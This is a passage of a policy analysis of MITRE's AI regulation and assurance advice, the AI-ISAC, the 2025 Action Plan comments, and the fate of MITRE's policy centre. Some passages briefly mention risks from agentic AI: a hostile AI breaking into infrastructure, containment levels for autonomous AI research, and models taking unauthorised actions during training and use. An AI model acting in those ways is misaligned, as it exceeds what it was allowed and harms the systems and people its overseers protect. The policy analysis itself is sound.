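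In the memo, MITRE called the AI-ISAC "recently established" but did not say who had established it. The federal government had not established it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025, and in February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that there was still no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describing an "ongoing policy dialogue".

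Part of the debate was about whether AI needs a separate body. Existing centres each serve one sector, such as finance or energy, whereas AI is used in all of them. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argued for using the existing centres. Companies already know and trust them, and with a separate AI body, a bank that suffers an AI-assisted attack would have two places to report it. But a flaw in one widely used model can affect hospitals and banks on the same day, and each centre sees only the damage in its own sector.

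By mid-2026 the government was moving toward MITRE's recommendations by other means. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In November a presidential task force discussed national reporting standards for AI developers and ways to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. However, THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) identified no new duty to report.

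### Audit trails, research rules and a national centre

The executive order proposed in the fifth recommendation would have required AI systems to keep records that investigators could use to trace misuse. Developers would also have had to disclose their training data and any foundation model (a large general-purpose model) they had built on. MITRE did not explain how an executive order could bind private companies. Presidents can direct agencies and set conditions for government purchases, but a general duty on developers would probably need an act of Congress. The administration that took office in 2025 had different priorities.

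MITRE proposed safe environments for research on AI that acts independently, with rules modelled on biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. It preferred this to limits on progress towards artificial general intelligence. This approach has the advantage of matching precautions to danger while letting research continue. However, AI developers may discover what a system can do only after training it, whereas biologists usually know which organism they are handling. MITRE did not define the levels or suggest what should move a project from one to the next.

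The National AI Center of Excellence would coordinate the other proposals. It would combine incident reports with intelligence about adversaries, pass lessons from one sector's regulator to another, and do its own applied research. MITRE gave it no power to license or punish, and did not say who should run it.

### The 2023 paper behind the memo

Much of this advice first appeared in MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security*, which Clancy, Robbins and colleagues published in June 2023. Four of its five authors were technical specialists. The fifth, Katie Enos, was on MITRE's government relations team and had spent almost two decades working in Congress. The five thanked Blackburn for his comments, and three of them later wrote the 2024 assurance paper.

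They argued that the public debate lumped together technologies with different dangers, and divided AI into three categories by how people use it:

| Category | Example from the paper | Main remedy in 2023 | Where it went in the 2024 memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a component | Face recognition in photos uploaded to the cloud | Assurance rules for each industry | Recommendation 2 |
| AI that augments people | A hacker who uses a language model to find software flaws | Audit trails, and penalties for the person | Recommendation 5 |
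| AI with agency | Auto-GPT, which split a user's goal into tasks and pursued them online | Stronger infrastructure and safe research | Recommendations 6 and 7 |

MITRE emphasized audit trails because of the second category. Criminal law generally punishes people for harm they intend, so a prosecutor needs evidence of what a person asked the AI to do. MITRE acknowledged that punishment comes after the harm and that some users would stay anonymous despite the records, so it also wanted outside watchdogs to be able to monitor trends as they happened.

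#### Assurance cases

For AI components, the advice was for developers to write an "assurance case" before deployment. An assurance case consists of explicit claims about how the system will behave, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. For a machine learning system, the claim might be that it performs to a certain level on a certain kind of data, with an alarm if the data changes. The idea comes from safety-critical software, where engineers had learned that passing tests and following good practice were not enough, partly because many accidents result from parts that work individually but interact badly.

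The best objection to an assurance case is that the developer assembles evidence for a conclusion it already wants to reach. A long, well-written case can then give false confidence. One answer is to use outside assessors, which *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) favours for this reason. By 2024 MITRE had replaced the assurance case with the Assurance Plan. The plan sets out more clearly who must do what, but it does not require anyone to write out the argument that the system is safe enough.

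#### A single regulator

In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published seven policy proposals, including one for national AI agencies. MITRE quoted them as typical of the debate. Clancy and his colleagues opposed a single federal agency to regulate and license AI, arguing that AI would soon be part of most technology. They wanted existing regulators to handle AI as it entered their industries. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already knew medicine and had rules for software as a medical device, so it would only have to learn about AI and could extend those rules to cover it.

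This works well for a tool that reads X-rays, but less well for a general-purpose model that the same company sells to hospitals, banks and the public. Ten regulators would each need scarce experts to examine the same model, and none would be responsible for dangers that arise during training or for uses outside regulated industries. A central agency could examine the model once and leave its medical uses to the medical regulator. MITRE later moved partway toward this approach by proposing a Center of Excellence, which would pool expertise centrally but have no authority over developers.

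#### Limits on computing power

The institute also wanted to regulate access to the computing power used to train AI. MITRE called this "misguided" because new methods were reducing the need for computing power, a worldwide limit would be very hard to enforce, and a partial limit would help America's adversaries. MITRE added that countries that signed a treaty would have to be prepared to enforce it militarily.

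Supporters of limits could reply with facts from the same paper. It reported that training a large language model from scratch cost millions of dollars, which confined the work mainly to big technology companies and well-funded startups. It also acknowledged that chips are easier to observe than uranium enrichment. LoRA, its example of a more efficient method, adapts an already trained model, so it does little to help anyone build the most powerful models. More efficient training would gradually make any fixed limit obsolete, but a government could revise the limit. MITRE's argument is therefore stronger against a world treaty than against a national rule requiring developers to report their largest training runs.

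#### Forecasts from 2023

The authors expected people misusing AI to be a greater near-term danger than AI acting on its own. They thought language models that can help plan cyber operations could appear in active conflicts before the end of 2023. They also reasoned that a hostile AI would have to break into systems by the same methods as a human hacker, only faster and on a larger scale, so better-protected infrastructure would help against both.

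The advice about infrastructure has held up better than the ranking of dangers. Hersman (2026) reports in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that Anthropic slowed the release of its Mythos 5 model in spring 2026 because of what it could do in cyber operations. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, including unauthorised actions by its models during training and use. The authors had illustrated AI with agency using an experimental program and theoretical scenarios, but by then it had become a practical concern for developers.

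### ATLAS, the laboratory and MITRE's own interests

MITRE says on the memo's last page that the centre's work is "free from political or commercial pressures" because MITRE is not allowed to lobby, develops no products, has no owners or shareholders, and does not compete with industry.

Two of MITRE's own projects appear in the advice. The centre offered ATLAS, MITRE's public database of attacks on AI, as an example of the national incident database that should work with the AI-ISAC. It also wanted the government to use MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab as the model for a network of laboratories for each sector. The centre identified the laboratory as MITRE's but did not mention that ATLAS was too, and it compared neither with an alternative.

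When the laboratory opened in March 2024, Clancy said it could be a blueprint for a national network, and MITRE said private companies would soon be able to bring their systems there for assessment (MITRE, 2024). In June, a month before the memo, MITRE began a project to expand ATLAS, and in October it launched an incident-sharing scheme with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). The scheme looks very like the arrangement the centre had recommended to the next president.

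Companies help pay for ATLAS through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs the project. The center's participants pay membership dues and fund its research, according to its *Get Involved*. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several banks. They count more than 45 new attack techniques and 20 new case studies. The contributors know a great deal about attacks on AI, and some also sell AI or security products.

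MITRE has a reasonable defence. ATLAS is free to use, and no shareholder gains if the government adopts it. An organisation that has built a database and a laboratory will recommend what it knows, and that experience may be the best reason to listen to it. An assessor that sells no AI is also better placed than a vendor to judge the vendor's system.

In MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025), its general counsel, Julie Bowen, names two exceptions to the promise not to compete: bids to run an FFRDC, and work that a sponsoring agreement covers. MITRE could gain work under those exceptions from new federal centres and laboratories. Gallo lists awarding FFRDC contracts without competition, and "mission creep" into new activities, among the issues that concern Congress.

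In December 2025 NIST announced a $20 million award to MITRE for two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. NIST linked the centres to the 2025 AI Action Plan and did not mention the memo, so there is no evidence that the memo's advice led to the award. But the award shows that MITRE can benefit when the government decides to build AI centres.

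MITRE's claim is fair if "commercial pressure" means pressure from owners who want a profit, but too strong if it means that MITRE has nothing to gain. A nonprofit can still want more contracts, more staff and a larger role, and the institutions the centre recommended could bring MITRE all three. Its proposals may still be good, but an incoming official would have needed to know who owned ATLAS, who might run the new laboratories and what the other options were.

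## The 2025 AI Action Plan comments and what became of the centre

The centre sent OSTP its advice on President Trump's AI Action Plan on 13 March 2025, eight months after its memo on AI regulation. MITRE (2025) urged the government to speed up the development and use of AI, mainly to stay ahead of China. According to MITRE's summary, the centre led the analysis. Blackburn was again the contact, with the centre's name below his, and this is the last AI submission known to carry that name.

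### Four levers and four areas

MITRE began from the point that AI technologies differ widely in maturity. Online shops already use recommendation engines, while computing modelled on the brain is still a subject of basic research. MITRE therefore reused a scheme from one of its 2023 papers, in which a technology moves from basic research through applied research and product development to the market. The government can help it along with four "acceleration levers":

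| Lever | Purpose | Examples in AI | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulate | Make early research less risky for institutions | Quantum AI, brain-like computing | Fund research and offer tax incentives |
| Mobilise | Involve users early in development | Drug discovery, self-driving vehicles | Support innovation hubs and clarify the rules |
| Demonstrate | Show that AI works in practice | Defence planning, medical diagnosis | Run pilot projects and provide data and test sites |
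| Engage | Spread mature technology through industry | Factory automation, fraud detection | Offer tax credits, grants and training subsidies |

MITRE wanted the Action Plan to assess how close each technology was to the market and then choose the right policy tool. This would help direct public money to where it is needed, but MITRE did not explain how to measure maturity. The maturity of a language model is particularly hard to judge, because the same model can be a commercial product in customer service and an untested idea in a hospital.

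The rest of the reply covers partnerships, adoption, security and the workforce. On partnerships, MITRE asked for shared data and computing, and for "Grand Challenges", ambitious national goals that government, industry and universities would set together. It suggested challenges in biotechnology, semiconductors, domestic energy, advanced manufacturing and cybersecurity.

It attributed the slow adoption of AI to a lack of expertise, outdated purchasing and data-sharing rules, and too much fear of risk. It proposed legal protection for early adopters and pilot projects in fields where companies had little reason to invest. It also recommended modular systems, so that an agency could replace one supplier's component with another's.

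The security advice was the most specific. MITRE wanted the government to vet staff in critical private AI programmes, much as it vets people for security clearances, with guidelines finished in 2025 and in full use by 2026. It also recommended updating export controls as intelligence about threats came in, instead of relying on fixed lists. MITRE proposed a national incident strategy that would treat attacks on AI systems separately from attacks that use AI. After a hack on a data centre, the priority would be to restore the systems and protect the intellectual property. If an enemy used AI to attack a power grid, the priority would be to contain the damage and maintain public confidence.

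For the workforce, MITRE recommended teaching AI in schools, apprenticeships that companies would help to fund, and retraining online or at community colleges.

### Federal Frontier Labs

The most ambitious proposal was for Federal Frontier Labs, where the government would do advanced AI research with private developers and universities. MITRE (2025) developed the idea in its reply of 29 May 2025 on the government's AI research plan. Private companies would continue to build general-purpose models, which the labs would adapt to government work. The labs could also use government data to train specialised models for science, defence and intelligence. A health lab, for example, might train a model on records from veterans' hospitals, which no company could obtain on its own.

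The labs would also research subjects with less commercial appeal, including small models that can run on low-power devices, alternatives to the transformer (the design behind today's large language models), and federated learning. Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with its owner, so it could reduce the privacy risk in the hospital example.

MITRE proposed self-contained computing "pods" that the government could buy from industry and have working within 12 months of authorisation. Pods at Energy Department laboratories would serve open science. Pods for restricted data would go to military laboratories, FFRDCs or similar university centres, and classified work would take place at national security data centres.

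MITRE argued that companies will not invest enough in public problems with small markets, and that they lack the government's data. That is a good case for public spending but not necessarily for new institutions. The May reply mentions a partnership between Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI as work the labs could expand, but the government could also sign more such agreements. MITRE did not compare the two options, estimate the cost or say who would run the labs. A specialised model might also fall behind when the next general-purpose one appears, so the labs could face repeated retraining costs.

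MITRE again had an interest in the outcome, because FFRDCs were among the proposed sites. It also cited its own Federal AI Sandbox as an example of the secure computing it had in mind.

### Comparison with the Action Plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The table below compares MITRE's March proposals with the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents.

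| MITRE, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Frontier Labs | No such labs, but more access for researchers to companies' computing and models | Weak |
| Grand Challenges | None by that name, but projects on standards in fields such as healthcare and energy | Weak |
| Government computing at three levels of secrecy | Secure computing for restricted federal data, and more classified computing | Partial |
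| High-quality data sets | Large scientific data sets, with minimum quality standards | Close |
| Pilot projects | Regulatory sandboxes, AI Centers of Excellence and testbeds | Close |
| Legal protection for early adopters | No such protection, but a review of trade commission cases that burden AI | Weak |
| Modular systems and faster purchasing | A purchasing "toolbox" that lets agencies choose among several models | Partial |
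| Fewer, targeted rules | Repeal of rules that hinder AI, and possible funding limits for states with restrictive laws | Partial; the plan goes further |
| AI assurance | An assurance standard for intelligence agencies, and evaluation guidelines for all agencies | Partial |
| Standards for auditing AI systems | Research into how models work, but no audit standards | Weak |
| Sharing of threats and incidents | An AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security | Close |
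| National incident response strategy | AI added to existing response plans | Partial |
| Vetting of private AI staff | Work with developers on insider threats, but no new clearances | Weak |
| Trusted suppliers | AI infrastructure free of adversaries' technology | Close |
| Export controls that follow the threat | Location checks on chips, more intelligence work and new controls on chipmaking parts | Partial |
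| Monitoring of adversaries' AI | Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Close |
| AI teaching, apprenticeships and retraining | Federal support for all three | Close |

The AI-ISAC is closer to the centre's 2024 memo than to its March reply, in which MITRE asked for information sharing but did not name a body to handle it. The plan also covers several major subjects that MITRE left out, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and faster permits for data centres.

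None of the matches shows that MITRE influenced the plan, because many other comments made similar requests. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Just Security reviewed the submissions and found that Anthropic, Google and others also wanted more training for workers, and that three think tanks proposed a national database of AI incidents. MITRE's most distinctive idea, the Federal Frontier Labs, is not in the plan. Any influence would be hard to trace, because MITRE allowed the government, on the cover of its reply, to reuse the contents without attribution.

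### From mandates to "minimal, targeted rules"

In July 2024 the centre wanted compulsory audit trails, disclosure of training data and assurance plans. By March 2025 it asked only for auditing standards and practices, and no longer mentioned disclosing training data. It recommended "minimal, targeted rules to ensure AI's practical success" and presented assurance as a way to speed up adoption, with a "minimal federal footprint". It also dropped its requests for money for alignment research and for a National AI Center of Excellence.

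The two documents still had much in common. The memo had already linked assurance to adoption and opposed limits on progress towards artificial general intelligence. In March, MITRE still wanted robust policies where none existed and tough legal limits on misuse. OSTP had also asked a narrower question than the memo's, about how to keep America dominant in AI and avoid burdensome requirements.

The change can be read as ordinary nonpartisan advice, in which elected governments choose the goals and the adviser helps reach them. President Trump wanted fewer rules, so a second request for mandates would probably have achieved nothing. By presenting assurance as an aid to adoption, the centre gave the new administration a reason to keep testing AI systems.

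The less flattering reading is that MITRE told the government, its main customer, what it wanted to hear. The government was cancelling MITRE contracts while the centre prepared its reply. MITRE's memo had called auditability "vital for tracking misuse of AI", a claim about the technology that did not depend on who was in office. The March reply cites MITRE's 2024 assurance paper but not the memo, and gives no reason for dropping the mandate. The centre could have accepted the government's goals and still warned that investigators would find misuse harder to trace without compulsory records. Its failure to do so is the best evidence for this reading.

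In its May reply, eleven weeks later, MITRE again set out its four-step assurance process, asked for a network of assurance laboratories, and wanted existing regulators to find and reduce AI risks in their own sectors. It also mentioned "targeted regulation" as a response to critical threats from adversaries, but did not repeat its earlier call for compulsory audits or disclosure. MITRE thus kept most of its technical advice the same under both presidents, and mainly changed what it wanted the government to require of companies.

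### The evidence on the centre's status

The May reply does not mention the centre. It lists Katie Enos of the government relations team and Michael Garris as contacts, and gives that team's email address instead of the centre's. The reply's web page names five authors, including Garris, instead of the centre, and the heading "What did we find?" has become "What do we recommend?" Three of the five, Clancy, Robbins and Enos, had also helped to write MITRE's 2023 paper on AI regulation.

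| Date | Event or document | Evidence about the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2025 | MITRE's news page | The page lists the centre among MITRE's organisations |
| 13 March 2025 | Reply on the AI Action Plan | The cover names Blackburn and the centre |
| 2 April 2025 | Notice of 442 layoffs | Press reports do not mention the centre |
| 29 May 2025 | Reply on the AI research plan | The cover names Enos and Garris and omits the centre |
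| October 2025 | Powner's return to GAO | The centre's founding director has left MITRE |
| April 2026 | Appointment of a vice president for external affairs | The announcement does not mention the centre |
| July 2026 | MITRE's presidential transition page | The page still names the centre |

The layoffs, which affected about 4 per cent of MITRE's staff, came between the two replies. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts*, reported that the jobs in McLean, Virginia, would end by 3 June. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, claimed to have cut $28.5 million by cancelling 11 MITRE contracts, although journalists had found many mistakes in its figures.

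Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* reported a broader explanation from Mark Peters, who had become chief executive the previous September. He said MITRE had drifted into consulting and was already returning to running FFRDCs and doing "hard engineering", a shift the cancelled contracts had accelerated. He also said the company was focused on the new administration's priorities, and that some of the layoffs involved work it expected to shrink or disappear.

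Neither article mentions the centre or lists the units that lost staff, though a policy centre outside the FFRDCs might seem an obvious target for such a strategy. There is also no evidence that the layoffs caused the change in MITRE's submissions. The May request was about research, so MITRE may simply have given the reply to its AI specialists.

MITRE's web pages are weak evidence of what became of the centre. The general policy page does not name it, but MITRE was using the same opening text in March 2025, when the centre was still answering requests. Around then, the menu on MITRE's news page linked to the general policy page, and the news page also offered the centre as a search filter. In July 2026, MITRE's transition page described the centre in the present tense, but MITRE had written that page for the 2024 election and may not have revised it.

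The National Academy of Public Administration's directory is no more reliable. It lists Powner as acting managing director for congressional relations at GAO from 2025, but also as the centre's executive director from 2020 to "Present". It dates his academy membership to 1969, almost two decades before his first listed job.

Web searches found no announcement that MITRE had closed, merged or renamed the centre, and no later position for Blackburn. The evidence shows only that by the end of May 2025 MITRE had sent the government a major AI submission without the centre's name on it. The centre may have closed, become part of another team, or continued with less public work.

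### MITRE's policy work since then

MITRE's communications and government relations staff now handle its contacts with politicians. In April 2026 the company appointed Sara Prentice as vice president of communications and external affairs, with responsibility for engagement with policymakers as well as for the brand and media relations (MITRE, 2026). She had been communications director at Idaho National Laboratory, whereas Powner had come from auditing government programmes. MITRE lists Enos, Luke Ballman and Julian Hoffman as its government relations contacts for congressional staff.

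The May 2025 reply is the latest MITRE submission on AI policy that web searches found. OSTP (2025) later invited comments until 27 October on federal rules that hold back AI, as the Action Plan had recommended. This subject was close to the centre's earlier work. In January 2026 NIST issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). MITRE may have answered either request without publicising its reply.

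MITRE's practical work on AI has grown. In December 2025, NIST funded two centres that will develop AI agents for industry, and MITRE (2025) said it would operate both. NIST said when it announced the award that the centres would also develop ways to evaluate the technology.

In August 2026 NIST made the centres' work part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Each centre has a two-year project. The manufacturing centre is to use AI to increase drone production capacity tenfold, and the cybersecurity centre is to build agents that detect and repair attacks on power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The Genesis Mission is organised around national challenges, much like the Grand Challenges MITRE had proposed, but NIST did not credit MITRE with the idea.

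MITRE still promotes assurance in the terms the centre used in March 2025. In MITRE's August 2026 newsletter, *Activating the National Vision for Science*, Peters said that independent testing and evaluation "are not barriers to adoption, they are what enable adoption at scale". The same issue reported that MITRE had recently hosted an association of congressional staff who work on AI, and invited readers to contact the government relations team for more information.
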